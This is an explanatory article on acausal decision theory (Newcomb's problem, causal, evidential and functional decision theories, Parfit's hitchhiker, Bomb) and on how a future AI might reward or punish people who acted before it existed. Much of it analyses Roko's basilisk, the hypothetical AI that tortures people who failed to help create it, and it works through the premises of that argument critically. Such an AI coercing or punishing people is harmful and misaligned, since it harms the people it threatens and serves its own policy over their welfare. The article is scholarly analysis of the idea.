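# Acausal reasoning by advanced AI about people who lived before it

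## How a later choice can matter to an earlier one without causing it

One decision has acausal influence on another when the second depends on the first through prediction or shared reasoning, although neither causes the other. The idea belongs to decision theory, the study of what makes a choice rational, and philosophers have mostly written about it using puzzles with boxes of money or pairs of identical reasoners. Some writers have also applied it to artificial intelligence, particularly to people who make their choices before an advanced AI exists (the earlier agents) and the AI that exists afterward (the later agent). The two may never meet.

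Suppose that engineers build a very capable AI some decades from now. Its records of the time before it existed are good enough to show who worked to bring it about, who campaigned against it and who never thought about it. It can reward these people, punish them or leave them alone. Because they have already acted, punishing them would not make anyone in the past work harder, and rewarding them would take resources that the AI could use for something else it wants. On the ordinary view of choice, the AI should care about the past only where that helps it with the future.

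Several arguments assume that an AI's choice can somehow matter to people who chose before it existed. The best known is Roko's basilisk, the 2010 argument that a future AI would punish people who knew of it and did not help to create it. Others involve promises and bargains instead of punishment. Whether the AI's choice can matter in this way is a special case of the dispute over Newcomb's problem, a game with two boxes that philosophers have argued about since 1969.

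### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the game, and *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (Nozick, 1969) introduced it to philosophers. A player faces two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The player may take both boxes or only the opaque one. Before the player chooses, a predictor with an excellent record predicts the choice, and she puts the $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if she expects the player to take that box alone. When the player chooses, nothing they do can change what is in the box.

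One argument is that the player should take only the opaque box, because people who do so nearly always get $1 million, while people who take both nearly always get $1,000. The other is that the player should take both, because the million is already there or already missing, and either way taking both yields $1,000 more. Nozick observed that almost everyone finds the answer obvious, but that people split about evenly over what it is. Opinion is still divided. In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers reported in the encyclopedia article *Newcomb's problem*, 39.0% chose both boxes and 31.2% chose one.

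The predictor need not be anything like perfect for the first argument to go through. Let *p* be the probability that she is right, and suppose it is the same for both kinds of player. Then:

- taking one box is worth *p* × $1,000,000 on average;
- taking both is worth $1,000 + (1 − *p*) × $1,000,000.

The first sum is larger when 2*p* × 1,000,000 > 1,001,000, which means *p* > 0.5005. So a player who values each dollar equally does better on average by taking one box if the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time, which is barely better than a coin. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) uses an accuracy of 99%, at which taking one box is worth $990,000 on average and taking both is worth $11,000.

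Accuracy is a slightly misleading measure. If 99 of 100 players take one box and the predictor fills the opaque box for everyone, she is right 99% of the time. Yet each player should take both boxes, because the million is there regardless. The relevant measure is sensitivity, which is how much the earlier agent's choice varies with what the later agent would actually do. In this case, it is the chance that the opaque box is full if the player takes one box, minus the chance that it is full if the player takes both. Leaving the $1,000 is worthwhile when this difference multiplied by $1,000,000 exceeds $1,000, so the difference must be greater than 0.001, and for this predictor it is zero.

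The required accuracy is also this low only because the $1 million prize is a thousand times the $1,000 given up. If the opaque box could hold only $2,000, the predictor would have to be right more than 75% of the time.

The predictor moves first and the player second, so in the AI case the people who lived earlier are the predictors and the AI is the player. These roles are easy to reverse because we tend to picture the superintelligence as the predictor.

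### A prisoner's dilemma against a copy

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a version in which the players are perfect psychological twins who sit in separate rooms and know they reason identically. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000. If both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing.

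These are the same four sums as in Newcomb's problem. The philosopher David Lewis argued in 1979 that a prisoner's dilemma of this kind is a Newcomb problem for each player, with the twin's choice in the role of the opaque box. Neither twin can affect the other's choice, but one will never defect while the other cooperates.

### Three ways to choose

A follower of causal decision theory (CDT) chooses the act whose causal effects are best. She gives some probability *q* to the million being in the box, and since her choice cannot move the money, *q* is the same for both options. Taking one box is worth *q* × $1,000,000 and taking both is worth $1,000 more, so she takes both whatever *q* is. She defects against her copy for the same reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* calls cooperating with a twin "auspicious but not efficacious", meaning that it is a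 sign of a good result but does nothing to bring it about.

Defenders of CDT accept that one-boxers end up richer. They usually reply that Newcomb's predictor rewards irrational people, much as an eccentric billionaire might reward people for believing that the sky is green. Some also grant that it would be rational to turn oneself into a one-boxer before the game, but hold that taking one box during it is still irrational. Yudkowsky and Soares object that the billionaire comparison is unfair because the predictor responds only to what a player will do, not to how the player reasons, and any player can leave the $1,000 behind.

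Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the rule of choosing the act that would be the best news, given everything already observed. Leaving the $1,000 behind is strong evidence that the million is in the other box, and cooperating is evidence that one's copy cooperates too. So a follower of EDT takes one box and cooperates.

Logical decision theory (LDT) is a family of newer theories whose followers reach those same two answers for a different reason. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* states the principle as: "Choose as if controlling the logical output of your decision algorithm." A follower of LDT who faces her copy thinks of herself as deciding the result of reasoning that is going on in both rooms. If the result is "cooperate", both cooperate and she gets the million, and if it is "defect", both defect and she gets a thousand. She sees Newcomb's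 problem the same way, because an accurate predictor has in effect already worked through the player's reasoning.

Yudkowsky and Soares explain the link with two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Someone who sees one show 7336 for 6288 + 1048 can be confident that the other will too. No signal passes between them, and they may be different makes, but they agree because they perform the same calculation. An imperfect calculator or predictor weakens this dependence without removing it. The colors of two calculators that both happen to be pink are not linked in this way, because if one owner had bought a green calculator instead, the other would still be pink. Acausal influence is a link like the one between the calculators' answers. Nothing travels back in time, and every physical event involved has ordinary causes that come before it.

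Someone might object that this is only a common cause, since the player's character produced both the prediction and the later choice. A follower of LDT can accept nearly all of that as physics, but she disagrees with a follower of CDT about what to hold fixed when comparing options. The follower of CDT imagines her act changing while the prediction stays the same. The follower of LDT lets the prediction change along with the act, because she thinks that holding it fixed means considering a case that cannot occur (or hardly ever occurs).

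### Where EDT and LDT part

On the two puzzles so far, EDT and LDT look interchangeable. They come apart when a correlation has nothing to do with prediction or reasoning. In a standard example, smoking does not cause cancer, but a lesion causes both cancer and a taste for smoking. A follower of ordinary EDT gives up smoking, because lighting up would be bad news about the lesion. Followers of CDT and LDT smoke if they enjoy it: the lesion neither predicts their choice nor computes it. (There are refined versions of EDT whose followers smoke as well, but they then tend to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.)

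EDT and LDT also differ over how to use information the agent already has, and this difference matters much more for an AI looking back on the past. In a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes, the predictor puts $1 million in the second box only if she expects that the player, on seeing it full, would still leave the $1,000 in the first. When the player sees the million, a follower of CDT takes both boxes, as in the original problem. A follower of EDT does the same, because the player already knows what the boxes contain and the choice provides no further evidence about it. A follower of functional decision theory, one of the LDT family, leaves the $1,000. A stranded hitchhiker faces a choice with the same structure when he must decide, once safely in town, whether to pay the driver who rescued him.

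Leaving the thousand looks like throwing money away. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that if the predictor is right 99 times in 100, people who would take both boxes nearly always find the second one empty, so a person who sees the million is nearly always someone who would leave the thousand. Schwarz argues in *On Functional Decision Theory* that a player who sees two full boxes is guaranteed $1,000 more by taking both, and that this choice is not wrong just because people who choose rationally here usually end up poorer. His objection is hard to dismiss. The LDT answer works only if we judge the player's policy, meaning the rule for what she does in each situation she might face, rather than her act once she has seen the money. The two sides disagree about which of these to judge.

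MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, compare the theories on all three puzzles:

| | Newcomb's problem | Dilemma against a copy | Both boxes transparent |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | two boxes | defect | two boxes |
| EDT | one box | cooperate | two boxes |
| LDT (functional version) | one box | cooperate | one box |

The right-hand column is the one that resembles the AI's position, since the AI has read the records and knows what people did. EDT no longer provides acausal reasons in that column. MacDermott and colleagues attribute the LDT answer there to a single feature, updatelessness, which means that the agent picks a policy without first conditioning on what she has observed. An agent who follows CDT with only this feature added leaves the $1,000 in the transparent game but still defects against her copy.

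The LDT family has three well-known members. *Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky 2010) proposes the theory of that name, in which the agent takes her present observations as given and chooses the output of her reasoning in that situation. *Towards a New Decision Theory* (Dai 2009) presents updateless decision theory, in which she chooses a whole policy without first discarding the situations that her observations have ruled out. Functional decision theory restates the updateless idea as a choice among the possible outputs of a mathematical function. Philosophers have begun to discuss functional decision theory in their journals, where Levinstein and Soares defend it in *Cheating Death in Damascus*.

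None of the three is finished. To use them, an agent has to know what else would be different if she had reasoned to a different conclusion, and nobody has a general method for working that out. Yudkowsky and Soares call this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. In toy cases the answer is clear because we are told that the other player is a copy or that the predictor is reliable. The connection between a future AI and someone who read an article about AI is far less clear.

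### Four reasons to reward or punish the past

An AI might treat earlier people well or badly without reasoning acausally. At least three more ordinary explanations are possible, and discussions of the subject often don't distinguish them from the acausal one.

An AI may benefit people who lived before it because its builders trained it to. Suppose a company trains an AI to pay royalties to everyone whose books it learned from, and to the heirs of authors who died before it ran. The AI pays because its builders wanted it to, so the causation runs forward in time as usual.

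An AI may want to influence people who are alive when it acts. If it needs volunteers for a new project, it might publicly honour those who helped with an old one, so that new recruits expect thanks as well. It could also publicly punish its old opponents to frighten its present ones. In both cases, the AI uses the past only to bring about effects in its future.

An AI may value gratitude, giving people what they deserve, or fulfilling the wishes of the dead for their own sake. Suppose a woman asks before she dies that a valley stay wild. Centuries later, an AI leaves the valley alone, although no living person knows of her request and nobody will ever find out whether the AI respected it. People do this for each other, and an AI with similar values might too. This requires no unusual decision theory, because the AI wants her wish fulfilled and leaving the valley alone fulfils it.

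The AI's acausal reason for following a policy is that earlier people could predict it. Imagine a research group that can finish only one of two AI designs and can work out how each finished system would behave. One would give the group a tenth of everything it produces, and the other would keep everything. The group finishes the first. Years later, that system no longer needs the group, nobody is watching, and it doesn't care about its makers or about keeping promises. It still hands over the tenth, because it reasons that if it were the kind of system that keeps everything at this point, the group would have foreseen that and left it unfinished. It reached this decision by asking which policy it would do best to have, given that the group could see the policy in advance, and not because anyone had given it sharing as a goal.

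One way to tell the cases apart is to ask what would change if nobody had predicted the later choice. If the researchers had picked a design by tossing a coin, the system's reason to pay them would disappear. The royalties, the public honours and the wild valley would be unaffected, because none of them depended on anyone having foreseen them.

In practice the motives mix, which makes intuitions about such stories unreliable. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that people are more willing to pay the hitchhiker's driver than to leave $1,000 in a transparent box partly because cheating a rescuer feels like a betrayal. Arbital's version of the story rules this out by stipulating that the hitchhiker doesn't value keeping promises for its own sake. Any example about an AI needs the same stipulation, because a grateful AI that follows CDT would also repay the people who helped it.

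Advance commitment can also look acausal, but it is usually causal. Yudkowsky points out that a player who can commit to taking one box before the predictor examines her has a causal reason to do so, because her commitment causes the prediction, which causes the million to be in the box. A follower of CDT would therefore commit if given the chance. An AI cannot commit itself before it exists, but its builders can commit it by designing it to treat earlier people in a certain way. If they have not, and the AI follows CDT, the earlier choices have already been made when it comes into existence, and it gains nothing by rewarding or punishing people for them just because they predicted it would.

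## Roko's basilisk: the argument and its premises

An AI that follows CDT gains nothing by punishing earlier people just because they could have predicted it. On 23 July 2010, a user called Roko asked what an AI that reasons acausally might do. He posted on LessWrong, Yudkowsky's community blog, whose readers often discussed timeless decision theory. The part that became famous is a single paragraph of his post, "Solutions to the Altruist's burden: the Quantum Billionaire Trick". Yudkowsky deleted the post within hours, so people who write about it rely on copies. For example, the anthropologist Beth Singler cites RationalWiki's copy in *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?* (2018).

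The burden in the title fell on people who donated to reduce existential risks, dangers that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. According to RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk*, Roko had written the day before about donors to the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Some felt guilty about neglecting their families, and some had partners who threatened to leave them over their donations.

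People around the institute hoped for an AI that would carry out humanity's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), meaning what people would jointly want if they knew more and had thought longer. In a passage quoted in the Alignment Forum's article on the basilisk, Roko suggested that such an AI may have "precommitted" to punish potential donors who knew about existential risks but "didn't give 100% of their disposable incomes" to reducing them. People who expected this would give more, which would make a good outcome more likely. He called the punishment unjust, but "the kind of unjust thing that is oh-so-very utilitarian". More than 150,000 people die every day, so an AI that could have saved them would count each day of delay as a very large loss.

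An AI cannot commit itself before it exists, so the charitable reading of "precommitted" is that the AI would follow a certain policy once running, and that people could predict this beforehand.

Roko's threat was also narrower than the one in most retellings. It applied to people who already took existential risk seriously, and perhaps to the less generous half of those who were already giving. People who ignored the subject would be safe. He thought anyone who had followed his reasoning was in more danger, because they had a better chance of simulating the AI in their heads.

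Roko's "trick" for avoiding punishment was to buy a lottery ticket, having firmly resolved to donate any winnings. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible outcome of the lottery happens in some branch of reality, so the buyer donates a fortune in some branch. Roko proposed that this would satisfy the AI. When a commenter asked whether he was really doing this, he answered "sure".

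Roko did not invent the underlying idea. Stuart Armstrong had written on LessWrong that March about "acausal blackmail" as a consequence of timeless decision theory, a point he took from a workshop talk by Yudkowsky. The name "Roko's basilisk" dates from early 2011.

### A reason not to build it

Roko drew his main conclusion in the comments under the post. One commenter objected that threats of torture would send a mob with pitchforks to the Singularity Institute's gates instead of bringing in donations. Roko agreed, writing, "I am on the side of the mob with pitchforks" (quoted in Bensinger's *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk*, 2015). He wanted the institute to replace CEV with a goal that could not lead an AI to threaten people who were trying to reduce existential risk.

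Many later accounts get this backwards. Bensinger gives examples from Business Insider and Outer Places that draw the moral that we should help the AI or it will punish us. The Conversation's *Elon Musk, Grimes, and the philosophical thought experiment that brought them together* presents Roko's question as a dilemma about whether to help an all-powerful AI into existence. As recently as July 2026, West Coast Stat Views' *I probably should have worked in a Matrix reference* reprinted a description by the writer Tom Chivers in which the basilisk demands help, without mentioning what Roko wanted.

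Bensinger attributes the mistake to confusing a conditional with an argument that uses it. The conditional is that if we build an AI of this kind, it will torture people who did not help. Someone who thinks the AI is inevitable may conclude that they should start helping, while someone who thinks we have a choice may conclude, as Roko did, that we should build something else. Bensinger also points out that the articles describing the basilisk as a fundraising argument never name anyone who used it that way.

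The misreading is understandable, because the lottery scheme is a way of complying with the AI, and a reader who saw only the post could easily take compliance to be the point. But the remark about replacing CEV is hard to reconcile with that reading, and RationalWiki, which has little sympathy for LessWrong, quotes it too. Its article, at least as it stood in 2021, nevertheless opens by comparing the basilisk to Pascal's wager, as an argument for accepting certain ideas about AI or paying to support them. It says only later that Roko was partly trying to expose a flaw in CEV.

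### Alice and Bob

The mechanism is easier to see with just two agents. In the Alignment Forum's version, Alice lives before Bob, knows his program exactly, and is certain that he will exist. The program makes Bob do things Alice likes if she has left him a large sum of money, and things she dislikes if she has not.

Setting aside the pleasant things for now, suppose the sum is $1,000, Alice would pay $5,000 to avoid what Bob would do to her, and doing it would cost Bob $100. Alice reads Bob's program and sees that she would lose more by keeping her $1,000 than by leaving it, so she leaves it. When Bob starts running, he finds the $1,000 and has nobody to punish. If his program had let her off, she would have seen that and kept the money. So Bob does better with a program that punishes, and he never has to spend the $100.

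Now suppose Bob follows CDT. Hurting Alice after the fact would cost him $100 and gain him nothing, so he won't do it. Alice can work this out from his program before he exists, so she keeps her money. A Bob who follows EDT won't hurt her either, because by the time he acts he already knows whether she paid.

If Bob follows an updateless form of LDT, he can make the threat credible. Alice predicted him by working through his program, so she in effect ran a copy of it. Bob sees himself as choosing what the program does both in her prediction and in his own time. If it punishes people who don't pay, Alice sees this and pays. He would therefore spend the $100 even if he found the money missing, for the same reason that a follower of functional decision theory leaves $1,000 in a transparent box.

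Roko's case differs from Alice and Bob's in two ways. Bob will exist whether or not Alice pays, but the AI in Roko's post needs people's help to come about, so if everyone refused there might be no AI to punish them. Bob also never has to carry out his threat, because Alice is the only person he threatens and she gives in. Roko expected many donors to fall short, so his AI would have to carry out its punishments. If 1,000 people knew of the threat and it persuaded ten of them to give everything, the AI would have to carry out 990 punishments to get ten donations. That might still be worthwhile if each donation saved a great many lives.

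### The five premises

To get from Alice and Bob to an AI that punishes real people for giving too little, the argument needs five premises:

1. A later agent can gain by carrying out a policy after the fact, when the people it was meant to influence have already acted.
2. An advanced AI would reason in that way.
3. Threats work on the people threatened.
4. Those people know enough about the AI for its real policy to affect what they do.
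5. An AI built on human values would approve of the punishment.

The list assumes that somebody builds the AI and that the AI can identify the people concerned. Other writers give different totals. Freethought Blogs' *Explaining Roko's Basilisk* (2020) counts "at least four" premises, while RationalWiki lists a dozen conditions, several of them about whether a copy of a person is that person.

The conclusion needs all five premises, which we can check by supposing that one is false and the rest are true. If no agent ever gains by following through (premise 1), punishing people for the past is a waste, and an AI that is good at achieving its goals would not do it. If an agent can gain by following through but the AI follows CDT (premise 2), the AI is like the Bob whom Alice could safely ignore.

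Premise 3 is false if people understand the threat and still refuse to give in. Punishing them would then use up resources without bringing in donations, so the AI would have no reason to adopt the policy. Roko offered little evidence that the threat could motivate anyone. In a footnote he mentioned one person at the Singularity Institute who was having nightmares about it, but that doesn't show that the threat would lead anyone to donate.

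Premise 4 is easy to overlook because people can be frightened without it. Suppose a woman reads about the basilisk and gives away her savings in a panic. She has never seen the AI's program, since nobody has written it yet, and she would have given just as much if the AI were going to forgive everyone. The AI can therefore benefit from her donation without punishing anybody. Her choice doesn't depend on what the AI would really do, just as a predictor who fills the opaque box for every player does so regardless of what the player will choose. This premise also explains the argument's name, since a basilisk is a legendary reptile that could kill with a glance. If the AI can threaten only people who are able to model it, then learning about the argument is supposedly what puts them at risk.

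An AI could also know that a threat would work and still refuse to make it, just as most people would refuse to kidnap a child even if they were sure of getting the ransom. Roko therefore needed premise 5. His AI was supposed to do what people would want on reflection, so he had to claim that they would want it to make the threat. He relied on the utilitarian view that hurting some donors is acceptable if it saves many more lives. Someone could drop the premise and worry about an AI with other values, but the argument would then no longer be an objection to CEV.

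An AI might punish its old opponents for ordinary causal reasons even if some of these premises are false, but Roko's argument gives no grounds to expect that.

An argument with five premises can easily fail even when none of them looks absurd. If each premise has a 50% chance of being true, given that the ones before it are true, the chance that all five are true is about 3%. Some months after the post, Roko put the chance of harm from such ideas at something like 1 in 500, which on the same reckoning corresponds to about 29% for each of five premises. Such a low figure will not reassure everyone, because the harm is so great. Anyone who wants to dismiss the argument has to show that a particular premise is false or extremely unlikely, not just that there are many premises.

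Retellings often add that the AI would punish a perfect copy of you, and that such a copy would be you. West Coast Stat Views asks why anyone should be terrified that a simulated character with their name might suffer. RationalWiki says the whole threat is meaningless without this view of personal identity, which seems too strong. Roko wrote about current donors finding themselves in a terrible future, and an AI could punish someone who was still alive without copying them. The AI would need a copy only if the person had died, and even then the threat might influence someone who didn't want another being to suffer because of them.

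### Rewards instead of punishments

In a friendly counterpart to the argument, a future AI rewards the people who helped create it, because people who foresaw the reward would help more. The original Bob already partly does this, since he does things Alice likes if she has paid.

Roko considered rewards in a footnote and rejected them. He argued that an AI that had already made the world as good as it can be could make things better for donors only by making them worse for everyone else, while punishing donors who gave too little might take very few resources. This isn't convincing, because a public thank-you takes almost nothing from anyone, and an AI that cares about people would have to count the suffering of those it punishes as a harm.

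The friendly version still needs premises 1, 2 and 4. The AI can reward people only after they have helped, so it must be able to gain by following through, and it must reason in that way. The helpers must also have known enough about the AI that they would have done less if it were not going to reward them. The AI has no acausal reason to reward someone who would have helped regardless.

A version of the argument based on reward can drop premise 3, because there is no threat for anyone to resist. Some people must still want the reward, but those who don't can ignore the offer and be no worse off than if the AI had never had such a policy. This version can also drop premise 5, because nobody has to show that human values would approve of torture. The AI need not even have human values. The system that gives a tenth of its output to the researchers who finished it, even though it doesn't care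 about them, is one example.

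## Why a later agent might keep a promise after it has been helped

Most people's first objection to Roko's argument applies equally to its friendly counterpart. By the time the AI exists, its helpers have already helped, so rewarding them uses resources and gains the AI nothing. If that is right, premise 1 is false, and a later agent has no acausal reason to keep promises or carry out threats.

The premise is easier to test with promises, because they raise no questions about torture or giving in to threats. A standard example is Parfit's hitchhiker, named after the philosopher Derek Parfit.

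### The hitchhiker at the cash machine

A man is dying in the desert with no money on him. A driver offers to take him to the city if he will withdraw $1,000 there and pay her. She cannot make him pay once they arrive, but she is extraordinarily good at spotting lies, and she takes him only if she predicts that he will pay. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares use, she is right 99% of the time, and dying would be as bad for him as losing $1,000,000. He cares only about his life and his money, so gratitude plays no part.

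Suppose he follows CDT and is now standing at the cash machine. Paying would leave him $1,000 poorer, and the driver cannot put him back in the desert if he refuses, so he walks away. If he follows EDT, he also walks away. He already knows that he is safe, so paying would give him no further evidence of a rescue and would leave him $1,000 poorer.

He can already work out in the desert that he would do this, so he cannot honestly tell the driver that he will pay. She therefore almost certainly leaves him there.

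A man who chooses a policy does a different sum. He asks how he would expect to fare, before the driver makes up her mind, if he were someone who pays in the city and if he were someone who does not. If her 99% accuracy holds for both kinds of people:

- someone who pays loses 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990 on average;
- someone who does not pay loses 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 on average.

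So he pays. He relies on this calculation even at the cash machine, when he knows he is safe. Yudkowsky and Soares explain that he isn't deceiving himself. He knows he is in the city, and he uses the rescue to identify which decision he is making, namely what his reasoning leads to when he finds himself safe. But he does not hold the rescue fixed while he compares his options. Because the driver anticipated that same reasoning, he imagines that if it led him to walk away, she would probably have left him behind, and that if it led him to pay, he would be alive and $1,000 poorer.

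An agent that chooses a policy without updating can still make full use of evidence, because its actions under the policy can depend on what it learns. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), the philosopher William MacAskill raises the worry that such an agent would ignore evidence. Suppose a woman expects to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, then tastes both and finds that she prefers hummus. If she judges her options by her old beliefs, she should apparently order avocado. Abram Demski, who favors the updateless theory, replied in the comments that she should not, because "order whichever I turn out to like" is itself a policy, and even by her old beliefs it beats "order avocado whatever happens". Choosing a policy without updating gives a different answer from updating in cases like the hitchhiker's, where someone has already acted on a prediction of what the agent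 would do.

*Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (Casper, 2020) describes a case called counterfactual mugging, in which the agent gets nothing for paying, unlike the hitchhiker, who got something for his $1,000. An honest predictor tells the agent that she has just tossed a coin. If it had landed heads, she would have given him $10, provided she predicted that he would hand over $1 on tails. It landed tails, and she asks for the $1. Before the toss, a policy of paying was worth $4.50 on average and refusing was worth nothing, so an agent who chooses policies without updating pays. He hears about the game only after the toss, so he could not plan for it. An AI would be in the same position with respect to everything people did before it existed, and would have to judge its policies from the standpoint of a time before it existed.

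Yudkowsky and Soares defend this reasoning by pointing out that even a follower of CDT would gladly bind himself to pay while still in the desert. They argue that if it is rational to bind oneself, it is also rational to act predictably as if one had. Binding also takes foresight and can cost money.

They also object that a follower of EDT would pay to wear a blindfold in the game with transparent boxes. She would take both boxes if she saw the million, and the predictor knows this, so she will probably find the second box empty. They think a rational agent should never expect to be worse off for learning something. Their main argument is that people who pay the driver get more of what they want. Loving parents would be pleased to hear that their daughter would pay, and it would be odd if they had to hide the correct theory of rationality from her.

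### When rewarding helpers is worth the cost

In the AI case, the AI is the hitchhiker and the earlier people are the driver. Let help be worth *B* to the later agent, and let each reward cost it *c*. An earlier person helps with probability *p* if the agent would reward her and with probability *q* if it would not. The agent rewards everyone who helps and nobody else. For each person who might help, then:

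- a policy of rewarding is worth *p*(*B* − *c*) on average;
- a policy of not rewarding is worth *qB*.

Rewarding is the better policy when *p*(*B* − *c*) > *qB*, which is the same as

(*p* − *q*)*B* > *pc*.

The left side is the value of the extra help the policy brings in, and the right side is the average cost of the rewards. The difference *p* − *q* measures how much the earlier person's choice depends on what the agent would really do. For the hitchhiker, *p* is 0.99 and *q* is 0.01, so a policy of paying gains him $980,000 on average and costs him $990.

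The policy can be worthwhile even when sensitivity is very low. In an illustrative case with *B* = 100, *c* = 1 and *q* = 0.10, rewarding is better when 99*p* > 10, so *p* must exceed about 0.101. Out of 1,000 people, 100 would help without any reward. If the policy leads one more person to help, the agent gains 100 but gives 101 rewards, for a net loss of 1. If it leads two more to help, the agent gains 200 and gives 102 rewards, for a net gain of 98. Most of the rewards go to people who would have helped anyway, because the agent in this model cannot tell them apart from the others.

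Larger rewards quickly become harder to justify. With *B* and *q* as before:

| Cost of each reward | *p* must exceed | Helpers needed out of 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.101 | 102 |
| 10 | 0.111 | 112 |
| 50 | 0.200 | 201 |
| 90 | 1.000 | impossible |

When *p* = *q*, the reward is pure loss. The same people help either way, and the agent pays them for nothing.

It is easy to misread *p* as the chance that someone helps because she hopes for a reward. But a donor who would be just as hopeful if the AI were going to forget her counts toward *p* and *q* equally, like the woman who gave away her savings in a panic over the basilisk. An AI might have thousands of such supporters and still have nothing to gain from rewarding them. (With threats, the agent bears the cost when people refuse, so the sum is different.)

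A follower of CDT can agree with this algebra, which describes which policy would be better to have if others can foresee it. But when the AI decides whether to keep its promise, it already has the help. It ends up with *B* − *c* if it keeps the promise and *B* if it doesn't, and *B* is larger whatever *p* and *q* were.

### The case against accepting a known loss

MacAskill turns that last point into a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. Under this principle, an agent who is certain of her situation and of what each option would bring should take the option that brings the most utility. An AI that already has the help and knows how much utility it would lose by giving a reward is in that situation. Anyone who accepts the principle has to say that the AI should give no reward, even if it would lose almost nothing by giving one.

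His main example is Bomb. An agent must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn her to death if she takes it. The right box is empty, and taking it costs her $100. A predictor, now long dead, simulated the agent and put a bomb in the left box only if the simulation took the right one. The predictor errs once in a trillion trillion cases. The predictor left a note explaining that she had expected the agent to take the right box and had therefore put the bomb in the left one. The agent is the last person in the universe, and nobody will ever predict her again.

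A follower of functional decision theory (FDT) takes the left box and burns to death. As a policy, taking the left box kills her once in a trillion trillion cases, while taking the right box costs her $100 every time. She would prefer the right box on those terms only if she valued her life at more than $100 trillion trillion. MacAskill thinks FDT's advice here is far less plausible than even the worst advice that CDT or EDT gives.

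Schwarz makes the same complaint with smaller stakes in *On Functional Decision Theory*. Someone can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, once. A follower of FDT refuses, because people who refuse rarely face blackmail. Schwarz replies that this person is already being blackmailed, and refusing can't change that. One could make the same objection to an AI that rewards its helpers in order to be the kind of AI that people help, since it has already been helped.

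Another of Schwarz's cases, Procreation, is even closer to that of an AI that owes its existence to its helpers. A man knows that having children would make him miserable. He believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT led its followers to remain childless, he would probably not exist, and he would rather exist miserably than not at all. So he has a child and is miserable. A follower of CDT in his place stays childless and has a much better life. Shared reasoning, rather than prediction, links the man's choice to his father's, but an AI that pays its makers because it would otherwise not exist reasons in much the same way, even though it too can be certain that it exists.

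Defenders of FDT have replied to Bomb in several ways. Demski says that a decision problem should include how agents get into it and how likely that is, and that we should judge agents by how well they do given those odds. People who would take the left box almost never find a bomb there. Another commenter noticed that MacAskill does not specify what the simulated agent sees. If she sees no bomb, a real agent who sees one can take the right box without departing from the best policy. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment theory* (2026) removes this ambiguity by stipulating that the predictor considered what the agent would do on seeing the bomb. FDT's followers then have to accept that the agent takes the left box and burns.

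*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* (2026) compares Bomb to ransomware. Suppose criminals encrypt a company's data only when they predict that it will pay them to restore it. A company that would never pay suffers almost no attacks. Very rarely, the criminals wrongly predict that it will pay, and it loses its data. This loss results from a policy that protects the company the rest of the time, though it looks senseless by itself. According to the essay, the comparison does not settle whether to judge the policy or the one bad case. Schwarz likewise says that neither side can prove its case from neutral premises.

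Whether followers of CDT or FDT do better depends on whom we compare. Among people already in the city, CDT's followers are $1,000 richer, but among people still in the desert, FDT's followers are far more likely to survive. Schwarz grants that an engineer who wants an agent to do well over its whole life should consider which situations its character will lead it into. He adds that FDT might still do worse by that standard, for example in a world where someone has set out to punish FDT's followers.

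Yudkowsky and Soares call such a world unfair because it punishes an agent for how she reasons rather than what she does. They claim only that FDT appears to do best in fair problems, and they admit that they cannot yet define fairness precisely. For example, they describe a game in which any agent loses if she acts as a copy of a particular follower of FDT would. The game responds only to behavior, but it is clearly unfair to that follower.

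For premise 1, the comparison in the desert matters more than the one in the city, as long as the AI's helpers could predict what it would do. If they could not, they were unlike the driver, and an AI that keeps everything for itself does better than one that repays them.

### When is a prediction linked to the decision?

The critics' other main complaint is that FDT does not specify when such a link exists. MacAskill adapts the example of the two calculators, imagining a foreign one that shows a minus sign exactly when an ordinary one doesn't. The two perform different calculations if the sign means the same in that country as in ours, but the same calculation in different notation if it means the opposite there. MacAskill thinks there is no further fact about which calculation the foreign machine performs. If so, there may also be no fact about whether a predictor ran the agent's reasoning,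 which would leave it unclear what a follower of FDT should do.

Many predictors don't run anything like the agent's reasoning. If Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two, a predictor can beat chance by asking players where they come from. On the most natural reading, a follower of FDT treats this as a mere correlation and takes both boxes. MacAskill objects that the appeal of taking one box never seemed to depend on how the predictor made her prediction. There are also many possible predictors between one who relies on nationality and one who runs a full simulation, and somewhere in that range a tiny change in the predictor would have to reverse the right choice.

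An AI looking back at its helpers faces this problem in practice. The helpers did not have its finished program, and may have relied on what its builders said in public or on how earlier systems had behaved. It is hard to say whether that makes them more like the driver or more like someone who judges by nationality.

Schwarz's more technical objection is that a follower of FDT has to ask what would happen if a mathematical function gave an output that it does not give. Anything follows from a false mathematical statement. If FDT does not lead to taking both boxes, then "if it did, the opaque box would be empty" and "if it did, the opaque box would contain a million" are both true. Yudkowsky and Soares regard this as a technical gap. Mathematicians reason sensibly about unproved conjectures that may turn out to be false, and an agent needs to know only how a particular prediction would have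 differed, so it is reasonable to hope that the missing method can be found.

Schwarz wonders why they don't ask the more ordinary question of what would have happened if the agent had been of a kind that chooses differently. This seems to be enough for the AI, which can ask what its helpers would have done if it had been less generous, without imagining that arithmetic is different. But this only helps it estimate *p* and *q*, and does not answer the complaint that paying is a known loss.

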